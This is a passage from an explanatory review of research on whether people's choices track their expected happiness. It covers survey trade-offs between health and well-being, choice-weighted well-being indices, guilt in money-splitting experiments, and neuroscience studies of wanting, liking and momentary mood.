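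Some people may have chosen health only because they could not imagine being ill and happy. Adler and colleagues therefore gave a random half of the respondents a short passage explaining that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. In the US, people who read the passage chose the life high in well-being about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not. In the UK the figures were about 52 and 49 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even among respondents who considered health least important for happiness, an estimated 32 per cent in the UK and 23 per cent in the US would choose the healthy life. One short passage may not have persuaded everyone, but it seems unlikely that all these people wanted health only as a means to happiness.

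Respondents' own health affected their choices more than the passage did. People in poor health were about 34 percentage points more likely than people in excellent health to choose the life high in well-being for themselves. When people chose for a friend, the difference was only 16 points in the UK and close to zero in the US. This makes it less likely that those in poor health had simply learned from experience that a person can be ill and happy, since that would be an equally good reason to choose the same life for a friend. Adler and colleagues suggest that people in poor health come to care less about health itself.

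The percentages depend heavily on the wording. "Not feeling happy" is much milder than misery, and more people might give up good health to escape chronic depression. An earlier survey of 13,000 people by three of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of responses favoured health over well-being. Most people in that survey preferred a life high in well-being to one high in income, but in the UK between 33 and 43 per cent chose the high-income life, depending on how the question described well-being.

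### Other goals or bad reasoning?

People who choose against their expected happiness may do so because they also want other things, but Christopher Hsee and his colleagues think many of them are making a mistake. As Benjamin and colleagues describe the theory, people give too little weight to how they will feel when they make choices, and too much to considerations that seem rational, such as money and anything else measured in numbers. Hsee calls this lay rationalism. For example, someone buying a sound system might choose the one with more watts even though she expects to enjoy the other more.

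The disagreement affects how economists price things that nobody sells. Suppose £1,000 a year raises residents' well-being by 0.1 points and a quiet street raises it by 0.3, which makes the quiet worth £3,000 a year in well-being. If residents give money 50% more weight in their choices than its effect on well-being implies, they will pay only £2,000. The £2,000 figure is better if they want money for good reasons besides happiness, such as leaving something to their children, but it undervalues the quiet if they overrate money because it is easy to count.

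Lay rationalism predicts the preference for money in all seven scenarios, though people with other uses for money would show it too. It doesn't explain the finding about the medical students' partners as well, because the partners' wishes are no easier to count than the students' own happiness. It also doesn't readily explain the results of a small pilot in which Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare a world where women have wider political and economic freedoms with one where they do not. Among students who chose the world they expected to make them less happy, more chose the one with the freedoms than the one without.

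Only 7 per cent of the Cornell students said that any choices they had made against their own happiness were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them. This is weak evidence against Hsee, because people who overrate a salary for reasons that seem sensible to them will probably defend their choice. The other aspects of life still mattered when the researchers asked what people would want themselves to choose instead of what they would choose, so the students were not simply giving in to temptation.

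A better test would vary which feature is described with numbers. Half the respondents could see exact salaries and a general description of the sleep each job allows, while the others saw exact hours of sleep and a general description of the pay. If both groups understood the jobs equally well and expected the same happiness from them, but each favoured the feature described with numbers, the numbers would be distorting their choices. Researchers could also ask people who have worked in both kinds of job which they would take again. Someone who knows that the better-paid job made her less happy, and would still take it, probably wants something from it other than happiness.

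Both explanations could be true of the same person. She may have a good reason to earn more for her family and still overestimate how much another $60,000 would help them. People can also have good reasons for choices that are not best for them. A student who moves to a duller town for her partner's sake, for example, may give up some of her own welfare. A classical utilitarian would approve of the move if her partner gained more happiness than she lost.

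### Kahneman's later view

Kahneman, who had helped to revive experienced utility in the 1990s, later gave up research on happiness. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* quotes his explanation from a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He no longer thought people try to maximise their happiness. Instead, he said, they "want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives", which leads them to make very different choices. His claim was about what people want and does not settle whether a satisfied person is better off than a happy one.

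The 2012 study partly supports Kahneman. Among the Denver patients, expected life satisfaction accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 55 per cent for how happy they expected to feel in a typical week. Life satisfaction also matched the medical students' rankings more closely than daily happiness did. But it left much of the weight they gave to prestige and their partners' wishes unexplained, so they wanted more than happiness and satisfaction with their own lives.

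The health survey suggests the opposite, because people were more willing to give up health for happiness than for satisfaction with life. Among people in the UK who had not read about adaptation, 57 per cent chose to be happy in poor health, while 46 per cent chose to be satisfied with life in poor health. The American figures were almost the same. But respondents may have understood "you feel happy" to mean that life as a whole is going well, which is close to what Kahneman meant by satisfaction. A clearer test of his claim would offer people a choice between a life of mostly pleasant days that they consider wasted and a life of mostly unpleasant days that they are proud of.

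## Can feelings and choices be combined in one measure of welfare?

Most of the choices that Benjamin and colleagues studied matched people's expected happiness, but the exceptions are a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of welfare. A happiness score leaves out the money and prestige that people chose over happiness, while a record of choices leaves out the shock from the amnesiac's toaster. Some economists therefore combine the two by asking people to rate their feelings and other parts of their lives, then using choices to work out how much each rating should count.

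### An index with weights taken from choices

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a paper they published in 2014, proposed a theory in which utility depends on "fundamental aspects" of well-being that surveys can measure. If w₁, …, wₙ are a person's levels of these aspects, a small change in her life changes her utility by about

Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + … + MₙΔwₙ.

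Each M is a marginal utility, the value to her of one more point of that aspect. Researchers estimate it from the trade-offs she would accept.

Suppose a woman rates her happiness, financial security and physical health from 0 to 100. She would be equally glad to gain 4 points of happiness or 2 of security, so a point of security is worth 2 points of happiness to her. She would also be equally glad to gain 3 points of happiness or 2 of health, so a point of health is worth 1.5 points of happiness.

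| Aspect | Weight | Last year | This year | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Physical health | 1.5 | 70 | 72 | +3 |
| Financial security | 2 | 50 | 45 | −10 |

The index falls by 1, even though her happiness and the plain sum of her ratings both rose. By her own weights she is slightly worse off, as if she had lost one point of happiness and nothing else had changed. The weights hold only near her present levels, because losing another point of security would probably matter more if she were almost destitute. They can also be used only to compare her life with her own life last year, because her neighbour may use the scales differently.

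Benjamin and colleagues had roughly 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of bundles drawn from 136 aspects of well-being. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom had high marginal utilities, as did happiness and life satisfaction. But the researchers described changes in words such as "slightly more" and did not record how much of each aspect people already had.

### What 896 people would trade

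In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used numerical ratings instead. They picked 126 aspects of life from a list of more than 2,000, and respondents rated each aspect of their own lives over the past year from 0 to 100. The respondents then chose between changes, such as 4 more points of financial security or 6 more points of family happiness. The size of each change was random, from 1 to 8 points, and some questions offered two losses instead of two gains.

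The abstract of the May 2025 version gives a sample of 3,358 people, the number who passed the quality checks. But the estimates in that version come from 574,282 choices by 896 people who had answered questions about all 126 aspects. Benjamin and colleagues give only the smaller sample in their revised abstract.

In their model, a person compares the size of each change multiplied by its marginal utility, with some random error. The probability that she picks the first change is

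Φ[(ln(M₁/M₂) + ln(Δw₁/Δw₂)) / σ],

where σ is the size of her errors and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If a point of family happiness is worth twice a point of her own and σ is 1, she prefers 3 points for her family to 4 for herself about 66 per cent of the time. At 3 points against 6, she is equally likely to pick either.

The average aspect has a value of 1 in the 2025 estimates. Children's health, which the researchers estimated from parents' answers only, came first at 67. The standard questions about happiness, life satisfaction and similar measures scored between about 1.6 and 2. Benjamin and colleagues also used software to group the aspects by the meaning of their wording, with these results for some of the groups:

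| Group | Relative value of one point |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

When the researchers grouped the aspects by hand, momentary feelings ranked above average but below family, finances, health and relationships. Moral aspects did worse, with "You doing your duty" ranked 103rd and "You feeling generous" 107th. In the revised abstract, the researchers conclude that people value family, money and health most, though not necessarily in that order.

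These values are for a small increase in each aspect, so an aspect can rank low because people already have plenty of it. They also depend on the size of a point, and one point of a child's health could be a much bigger change than one point of happiness. Benjamin and colleagues responded by measuring each aspect in standard deviations instead of points, which hardly changed the order (the rank correlation was 0.992). This makes it less likely that the ranking is a product of the scale, although a standard deviation of health may still be a bigger or smaller change in a person's life than a standard deviation of happiness.

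People may also give answers that make them look good. Benjamin and colleagues had respondents rate whether someone would play down wanting each aspect for fear of looking bad. These ratings explained 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and removing their influence left the order much the same. The survey's instructions may also have lowered the ranking of public goods. *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the instructions for questions about the community, the nation or the world told people to consider only themselves and their loved ones, so the answers can't show how much people care about strangers.

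### Norma's choice

The index assumes that choices reveal how much people value each aspect. But choosing can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024, revised 2025) uses an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin to explain the problem.

Norma has to divide £10 between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and would most like somebody else to give her all of it. A planner who relied on her choices would impose an equal split, believing it was best for her.

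The two utility functions below both predict that Norma will split the money. The second is the first plus a number W that depends only on her options. W is 0 when she can choose between splitting and keeping the money, and −7 when she has no choice.

| Situation | U | U + W |
|---|---|---|
| She splits the money and could have kept it | 5 | 5 |
| She keeps the money and could have split it | 1 | 1 |
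| Someone else gives her all of it | 10 | 3 |

The first function implies that she is better off when somebody hands her the money than when she splits it herself, while the second implies that she is worse off. In general, let U(X, x) be her utility from picking x out of the set of options X. She picks x over y when U(X, x) is greater than U(X, y), and adding any function W(X) of the set alone to both sides preserves the inequality. So U(X, x) and U(X, x) + W(X) fit the same choices from every set, and we can't tell from those choices whether replacing one set of options with another would help or harm her.

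Economists often try to avoid this problem by letting people choose whether to face a decision. If someone is indifferent between $2 and a task that would certainly earn her $3, they infer that making the decision costs her $1. This method would not work for Norma. If she lets a third person decide, knowing that he will give her everything, she has still turned down an equal split and will feel guilty.

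The inference assumes that choosing whether to decide has no emotional effect of its own. Bernheim and colleagues prove that we cannot test this assumption by observing choices. We can write her utility as u(x) + π(x, M), where u(x) is the value of simply receiving x, and π(x, M) is the feeling of picking x from the menu M, which is zero if x is the only item. Suppose we replace u with any other function ũ, and add u(x) − ũ(x) to π whenever the menu has more than one item. Her total utility and behaviour stay the same in every real choice, but the value of receiving x without choosing it can now be anything. If she first chooses between menus, a term for the feeling of choosing a menu can offset the change in the same way.

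### Weighing one feeling against another

A planner could ask Norma how she feels in each situation, but because she has several feelings, he also needs to know how much guilt outweighs a given amount of satisfaction with the money.

Bernheim and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers are better. When asked how happy he is, he answers 4, which is the average if hunger counts twice as much as fatigue. When asked how satisfied he is, he answers 5, which is the average if fatigue counts twice as much as hunger. His hunger and fatigue are the same both times, and only the wording of the question differs. The planner cannot learn from either feeling which weights are right.

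Their solution is to ask people what they would feel under each option, then estimate the weights on those feelings that best explain their choices. Researchers can then ask people how they feel about an outcome that somebody else has imposed, and apply the same weights.

Suppose Norma's satisfaction with the money is 5 if she splits it and 10 if she keeps it, but keeping it also causes her 6 units of guilt. If each unit of guilt offsets g units of satisfaction, she splits the money when 10 − 6g < 5, or when g is more than about 0.83. Her choices alone don't show how far g is above 0.83, so researchers need people who face varied trade-offs. But if she reports no guilt when somebody hands her the money, that outcome is worth 10 whatever g is, which is more than the 5 she gets from the equal split.

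### Guilt, money and a computer

Bernheim and colleagues tried this in 2021 with 2,740 people recruited online. Each participant made seven decisions about dividing money with a stranger. At one extreme, they could take $2 and give the stranger 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing, and 32 per cent chose the more equal option. At the other extreme, they could take $2 and give the stranger $2, or take $2.50 and give nothing, and 83 per cent chose the equal split. In other rounds, a computer imposed the same divisions.

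After each decision, participants rated the outcome for guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction, including how they might feel later. They also rated the options they had not chosen, and the researchers used all these ratings to explain the choices. With the other ratings held constant, people were 31 percentage points more likely to choose an option with the highest happiness rating than one with the lowest. The same difference in rating made them 39 points more likely to choose an option for overall satisfaction and 28 for financial satisfaction, but 13 points less likely for guilt and 10 for unfairness. So happiness and satisfaction did not capture everything people cared about, even after allowing for errors in the ratings.

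To express the results in dollars, the researchers estimated how much utility rose with each extra dollar the computer gave a participant while the partner got nothing. By this definition, receiving $4 from the computer is worth $4. Choosing the same division was worth only $2.68 on average when the alternative would have given the partner 50 cents, and $2.31 when it would have given the partner $2.

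On average, a division that left the partner with nothing was worth $1.03 more to participants when the computer imposed it than when they chose it. For more equal divisions, the difference was $0.37. A planner who relied on people's own choices would therefore overstate by about $0.80 how much better off the more equal divisions make them. But the average participant was not like Norma. Choosing $2 each over $4 and nothing was worth $4.34, and fair divisions were generally worth more when the computer made them. Most of the attraction of an equal split therefore probably did not come from avoiding guilt about the choice.

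These differences include more than the act of choosing. In the main computer rounds, participants did not see what else the computer could have chosen. When they did see it, the gain from having the computer choose a more equal division shrank to $0.17, which could easily be due to chance, but the gain for the selfish divisions was still $0.76. The partner would also learn whether the participant or the computer had made the decision, so some of the $0.76 may come from not looking selfish.

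In another part of the experiment, participants could avoid the decision by taking a payment, and their partner would never know about the decision. The usual method values taking part at the payment that leaves people indifferent between taking part and leaving. For the choice between $2 each and $4 with nothing for the partner, this method gave $4.11, while the ratings gave $5.01. The gap was almost as large in one of the other two games, and the methods agreed in the third. The option of leaving quietly seems to have made both leaving and staying less pleasant, and these effects only sometimes cancelled out.

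The evidence above concerns only a few dollars on a website. In separate surveys, people told Bernheim and colleagues that unpleasant emotions lead them to put off decisions about money, health and careers. This suggests that the problem extends to larger decisions, but not that guilt over $2 has the same weight as guilt over a tax cut.

### What the weights assume

Bernheim and colleagues openly adopt a restricted preference theory of welfare. They assume that people ultimately want only certain states of mind. Other people's fortunes count only through their effect on these states, so the mother whose son prospers abroad without her knowledge gains nothing. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues includes things outside the mind, such as a child's health, but it relies on the parent's own ratings. If the mother wrongly believes that her son is struggling, her index will be low.

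A hedonist can accept the ratings and still reject the weights. If people give feelings about losses extra weight when they choose, weights taken from their choices will overstate how unpleasant losses are. The hedonist can also say that Norman's hunger and fatigue can be measured on one scale, by how unpleasant each is. Bernheim and colleagues reply that there is no reason to assume that such a single feeling exists, or that people report it when asked about their "happiness". They add that people do not choose as if they were maximising happiness, but this will persuade only those who already think that choices set the standard for welfare.

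The weight on guilt may also reflect a motive that isn't a feeling. A woman who shares because she thinks keeping the money is wrong will probably also expect to feel guilty if she keeps it, and the model will attribute her choice to the guilt. Bernheim and colleagues tested for a general preference for equal divisions that the ratings didn't explain, and found almost none. But their test would miss a moral motive that rises and falls with guilt.

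### Forecasts, omissions and double counting

People often mispredict their feelings, but Bernheim and colleagues argue that weights based on anticipated feelings do not depend on accurate forecasts. Someone who picks a job she expects to be calm over one she expects to be exciting shows that she prefers calm to excitement, even if the job turns out to be hectic. To measure her welfare, researchers should apply her weights to what she feels once she is in the job. This is a good answer, but it requires researchers to ask her how she feels after she has started. In the experiment, participants rated both their present and expected future feelings in one session. Results were similar in smaller groups that rated the two separately or gave their ratings before choosing.

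A feeling missing from the questionnaire can also distort the weights. Bernheim and colleagues found that two underlying factors explained 73 per cent of the variation in their seven ratings and predicted choices about as well as all seven did. They take this as a sign that further questions would add little. The result shows that their questions overlap, but a feeling they never asked about, such as embarrassment, would not appear among the factors unless it varied with the others. Better evidence is that weights estimated in the games with a payment for leaving predicted choices well in the games without one.

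Overlap does little harm when researchers only want to predict choices, but it can distort an index. Suppose a point of a woman's happiness has a weight of 2 and a point of her family's overall well-being has a weight of 10. Her happiness rises by 5 points, and because she is part of the family, its well-being rises by 1. The index rises by 10 + 10 = 20, although the only underlying change is a gain in her happiness worth 10. Benjamin and colleagues reply that overlap does not bias the weight on any one aspect if respondents imagine only that aspect changing, as instructed. Even if respondents did this, anyone who adds the weighted changes together has to remove the overlap.

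Adding up indices across people raises the same problem. Suppose a mother gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and her daughter's a weight of 2, the daughter gives her own happiness a weight of 1, and points on the two indices are comparable. If the daughter's happiness rises by 5, the mother's index rises by 10 and the daughter's by 5, for a total of 15. A preference theorist might accept that total because the mother got something she wanted. A classical utilitarian would count the daughter's 5, plus any extra pleasure the mother feels.

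## Does the brain value things by way of feeling?

Bernheim and colleagues built their measure of welfare on the assumption that people ultimately want only certain states of mind. Some neuroscientists make the related claim that people choosing between options value each one by feeling something about it or by imagining how it would feel. Others think the brain first works out what an option is worth and that any feeling comes afterwards. People usually enjoy what they choose, which fits both views, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where people's feelings and choices don't match.

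### Patients who could reason but chose badly

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, and in the clinic he could reason sensibly about social and moral problems. But in daily life he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice, and he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

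Similar patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Damasio and colleagues found that they hardly sweated when they looked at disturbing pictures, although they could describe the pictures. Damasio concluded that they chose badly because they had lost the bodily reactions that normally guide choice. According to his somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), when a person considers an option that once turned out badly, she has a faint version of her earlier reaction, such as a tightening stomach, which steers her away before she has weighed the pros and cons. She doesn't have to notice the reaction, so the hypothesis doesn't strictly require affect, which is felt.

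In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins play money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Decks | Win per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. In a 1997 experiment, the researchers also measured sweating and stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they had worked out. The ten healthy players began avoiding the bad decks, and sweating when about to draw from them, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The six patients did not sweat in advance, and three of them still drew from the bad decks after correctly identifying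 them.

Later experiments suggested other explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks pay well at first, so players must abandon an early preference for them. When the cards were reordered so that the penalties came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people, so their difficulty may have been in giving up that early preference.

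The sweating is ambiguous too, because the bad decks also involve larger sums. When Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks. People also don't seem to need full feedback from the body to play well, since Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with high spinal cord injuries played about as well as others. Damasio had already allowed for this by suggesting that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without the body. That may be true, but it means no one can refute the hypothesis by measuring the body.

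The patients' cases show that this part of the brain matters for everyday decisions. They are weaker evidence that the patients chose badly because they lost their emotional reactions, since the damage could have caused both problems separately.

### Wanting without liking

Many researchers once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In the late 1980s, the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. Left alone, the rats would have starved in front of food, but they licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

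Animals can also want a reward more without enjoying it more. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrical stimulation to make rats eat eagerly, but the rats' faces showed no more enjoyment and sometimes showed more disgust. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with a mutation that raises dopamine levels ran faster towards a sweet reward but did not seem to like the taste any more than other mice did. By contrast, opioid drugs injected into a tiny area deep in the brain do increase the signs of pleasure.

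Berridge calls the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". The two usually occur together. But in 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state. Their memories of the salt were all bad, so remembered utility can't explain what they did.

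Something similar may happen in people. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively, and Berridge thinks the drugs increase wanting without necessarily increasing enjoyment. In 2008 he and Wayne Aldridge used Kahneman's terms to argue that dopamine can raise an outcome's decision utility without changing its experienced, remembered or predicted utility.

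This problem differs from mispredicting one's feelings or knowingly giving up happiness for something else. The medical graduates who wanted prestige could say why they wanted it, but a compulsive gambler may expect no pleasure from the next bet, think it a bad idea and still place it. An economist who inferred pleasure from that choice would be wrong even if the gambler had forecast his feelings perfectly. The separation between wanting and enjoyment also makes it unlikely that one affective quantity can serve every purpose in a model, since the number that best predicts how hard someone will work for a reward may be a poor measure of how much she enjoys it.

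However, a rat's facial expressions don't directly show how it feels. Babies born without most of the brain above the brainstem make the same expressions, so the reaction may not require conscious pleasure. This is why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. The experiments separate two brain processes very well, but they provide less evidence about felt pleasure.

### An equation for momentary happiness

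In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment. By the end they had an average of £28.51, but they were no happier than at the start.

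The researchers explained the ups and downs with the equation

Hₜ = w₀ + Σ γ^(t−j) (w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ),

where Hₜ is happiness after trial t and the sum covers every trial j up to that point. CR is the certain sum, if the person took it. If she gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payout, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual payout minus that average. The w's are weights, with w₀ as her baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older results matter less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had only about 8 per cent of the effect of a new one.

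In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people and smaller sums in euros. With happiness on a scale from 0 to 1, their average estimates were a baseline of 0.60, weights of 0.14, 0.06 and 0.15, and a forgetting factor of 0.81.

Suppose a woman at her baseline happiness of 0.60 gambles on €1 or nothing and wins. The average payout was €0.50 and she got €0.50 more than that, so her happiness rises by 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.105, to 0.705. By the next trial, 0.81 × 0.105 = 0.085 of this increase remains. If she takes the same gamble again and gets nothing, that trial contributes 0.06 × 0.50 − 0.15 × 0.50 = −0.045, and her happiness is 0.60 + 0.085 − 0.045 = 0.64. But if the second gamble had been between nothing and losing €1, getting nothing would have been a relief, adding 0.045 and leaving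 her at 0.73.

The equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in people's ratings in the original experiment and 54 per cent in the repeat. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones for points. The exact form of the equation is less certain. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared it with eight alternatives and found that it best described only 26 per cent of their participants. A simpler model without prediction errors best described another 20 per cent.

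The wording of the question also matters. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), people learned which of two pictures paid better. When they rated their feelings in general, prediction errors accounted for about half of the estimated effects on their ratings, and the size of the reward for about a fifth. In a second study, which asked how the choice or its result had made people feel, reward accounted for 71 per cent and prediction errors for 4 per cent. The payouts also differed between the studies, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

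Prediction errors matter less for total utility than for moment-to-moment changes. If a person's expectations are right on average, her pleasant and unpleasant surprises roughly cancel out over a long session, while the effects of guaranteed sums and expected payouts do not. The happiness of someone who always took gambles worth €0.20 on average would settle at about 0.60 + (0.06 × 0.20)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.66. She would stay a little above her baseline while she played but would not get steadily happier as her winnings grew.

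### Predicting choices from feelings

Rutledge's equation runs from results to feelings. *Models of affective decision-making* goes in the other direction. In its main study, 56 people rated how they would feel, or did feel, about winning and losing sums from £0.20 to £12. The following curve fitted their ratings best:

F(x) = β|x|^ρ for gains, and −β|x|^ρ for losses.

For expected feelings, β averaged 0.857 and ρ averaged 0.512. Since ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less feeling than the one before, and winning £10 feels only about 1.4 times as good as winning £5. For feelings after the result, ρ was lower, at 0.425, so people overestimated their reactions more as the sums grew. With these averages, the expected feeling for £1 is 0.86 and the experienced feeling is 0.82, while for £10 the expected feeling is 2.79 and the experienced feeling is 2.18.

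The same people also chose between certain sums and gambles. The model gives the probability of gambling as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

z = ½ω_G F(gain) + ½ω_L F(loss) − ω_S F(certain sum),

where the ω's are the weights that people give to their feelings. Take a gamble with an even chance of winning £10 or losing £6, when the alternative is nothing. F is 2.79 for the gain and −2.14 for the loss, so a person who weighs both feelings equally will probably accept. She will probably refuse if she gives the feeling about the loss more than 1.3 times the weight of the feeling about the gain. The researchers found unequal weights of this kind only when a gamble combined a possible gain with a possible loss.

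The researchers split the choices in half at random 100 times, and in 99 of the splits the feeling-based models predicted choices better than five models based on money. This doesn't settle whether feelings add anything, because the feeling function F is itself a function of money, and its shape may simply have fit the choices better. A further analysis used people's raw ratings of their feelings alongside the sums of money. Feelings about losses carried more weight than feelings about wins, but the sums lost carried no more weight than the sums won. That is better evidence that the ratings add something, though it does not show that the feelings caused the choices.

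Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall made a similar comparison in *Emotion prediction errors guide socially adaptive behaviour* (2021), with 1,016 people across four studies. In one of their games, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or can punish him by rejecting the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The researchers asked people what offer they expected and how they expected to feel about it, then how they actually felt when they saw it. This gives two prediction errors:

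reward error = offer − expected offer

emotion error = feeling − expected feeling

If a woman expects £4 and gets £3, her reward error is −1. If she expected to feel 60 on a 100-point scale and feels 35, her emotion error is −25. Both kinds of error helped to predict punishment, and emotion errors had the stronger effect. People with significant symptoms of depression made less use of emotion errors but used reward errors normally. As with the gambles, the researchers measured feelings without controlling them. Someone who has already decided to reject an offer may report more anger because of that decision.

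### Does feeling change the next choice?

In a third study, Parr and colleagues tried to change people's feelings about a result without changing the result. Each of the 421 people they recruited saw a sum in a box, a win or loss of up to $2, and then chose one of two pictures. Half the time, at random, they got the sum in the box whichever picture they had chosen. Otherwise they won 5 cents, lost 5 cents or got nothing, depending on the picture.

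Winning 5 cents feels worse to someone who has just missed $2 than to someone who has just avoided losing $2. In one experiment, people chose pictures and saw a box showing a sum they had missed or avoided losing. They were less likely to choose a picture again if the box had shown a larger sum when they received the picture's result. The sum had nothing to do with the picture, so someone who learned only from money would have ignored it. People also chose a picture again more often if it had left them feeling better than the researchers' model predicted.

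In the third study, the feelings people associated with a picture influenced their choices more than the money they associated with it (0.51 against 0.29 on a common scale). In the first two studies, money had influenced choices far more than feelings had (0.71 against 0.20 and 1.59 against 0.42). Parr and colleagues caution against reading much into these differences. All the pictures in the third study paid the same on average, so people could learn little from the money.

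Another possible explanation for the effect of the box is that people judged 5 cents to be a poor result compared with $2, and this judgement produced both the bad feeling and the later choice. Parr and colleagues reply that such a judgement is one component of an emotional response, so its influence on choice is an influence of affect. But if "affect" includes the judgement as well as the felt experience, their result is compatible with the view that value comes first and feeling afterwards. A stronger test would change how people feel without changing how they compare the two sums.

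In 2015 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues gave people propranolol, which dampens bodily arousal, and found that it reduced their aversion to losses without changing their general attitude to risk. The size of the reduction depended on the dose relative to body size and on people's initial loss aversion. This suggests that arousal contributes to some choices, but arousal need not be felt as pleasant or unpleasant.

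### Is affect the only value?

Shenhav makes the boldest claim for feeling in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposing that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. Motivated behaviour here excludes habits people carry out without evaluating anything. On his account, every situation people can imagine comes with feelings, even if they are faint or nearly neutral, and situations that are easier to imagine have more influence on what people do. People then do whatever seems likely to bring them closer to the good feelings and further from the bad ones.

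Models of choice usually start with a goal, such as finishing a grant application. Shenhav argues that they cannot explain why a person has that goal and not another. In his account, the goal comes from the feelings the person is currently imagining. A researcher with a grant deadline, for example, can imagine the relief of submitting, the embarrassment of missing the deadline and the pleasure of lunch. She keeps writing while embarrassment is the most vivid of these, and stops when her hunger becomes stronger.

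Shenhav's broad definition of affect makes his hypothesis hard to test. He can say that someone who chose without noticing any feeling had a faint one. The hypothesis does predict, for example, that ratings of affect should predict choices better than objective measures of reward. The gambling study fits this. But in all three studies by Parr and colleagues, money still influenced choice after controlling for affect, and their simulations suggested that errors in estimating affect could not explain this. Shenhav could answer that a single rating of pleasantness misses other feelings. The rats that rushed to the salty lever are a harder case, because he would have to say that they expected to enjoy something they had only ever disliked.

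Other evidence supports the rival view. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and found brain cells whose activity varied with each offer's value to the monkey, whichever juice it was. A feeling might come from such a signal instead of producing it. Similarly, *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of outcomes that were better or worse than expected. Rutledge's equation also calculates happiness from expectations and results. In his brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, was related to people's later happiness, but the researchers found no significant evidence that events affected happiness through this activity.

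Two further findings complicate both views. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that a drug that boosts dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness, so dopamine may influence feeling after all. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), people chose between options whose chance of paying was unrelated to the size of the prize. Their happiness depended on surprises about whether an option paid, from which they could learn something useful for later choices. Surprises about the size of the prize affected their behaviour but not their happiness. If that is right, happiness does not reflect everything people take into account when they choose.

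The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different question, about what an emotion is. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need, and people feel the state of their bodies as more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. They then interpret this state using concepts learned from their culture and past experience, so a racing heart may be fear at the top of a cliff and excitement at the start of a race. Barrett denies that each emotion has its own brain circuit or pattern of bodily changes. In 2018 she, Erika Siegel and colleagues analysed about 200 studies and found that bodily responses varied widely within each emotion and overlapped between emotions.

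Critics point out that stimulating particular areas of an animal's brain can produce distinct behaviours, such as attack or flight. In 2015 Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar also distinguished several emotions from patterns of activity across the human brain. Barrett regards such patterns as statistical summaries that need not appear in every instance of an emotion. If she is right, an economist can still add a term for fear to a model and test whether it improves predictions, but should not expect the term to correspond to one fixed quantity in the brain. Her view also supports Shenhav's account, which relies mainly on pleasantness and arousal and does not need a separate system for each emotion.

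### From choice to welfare

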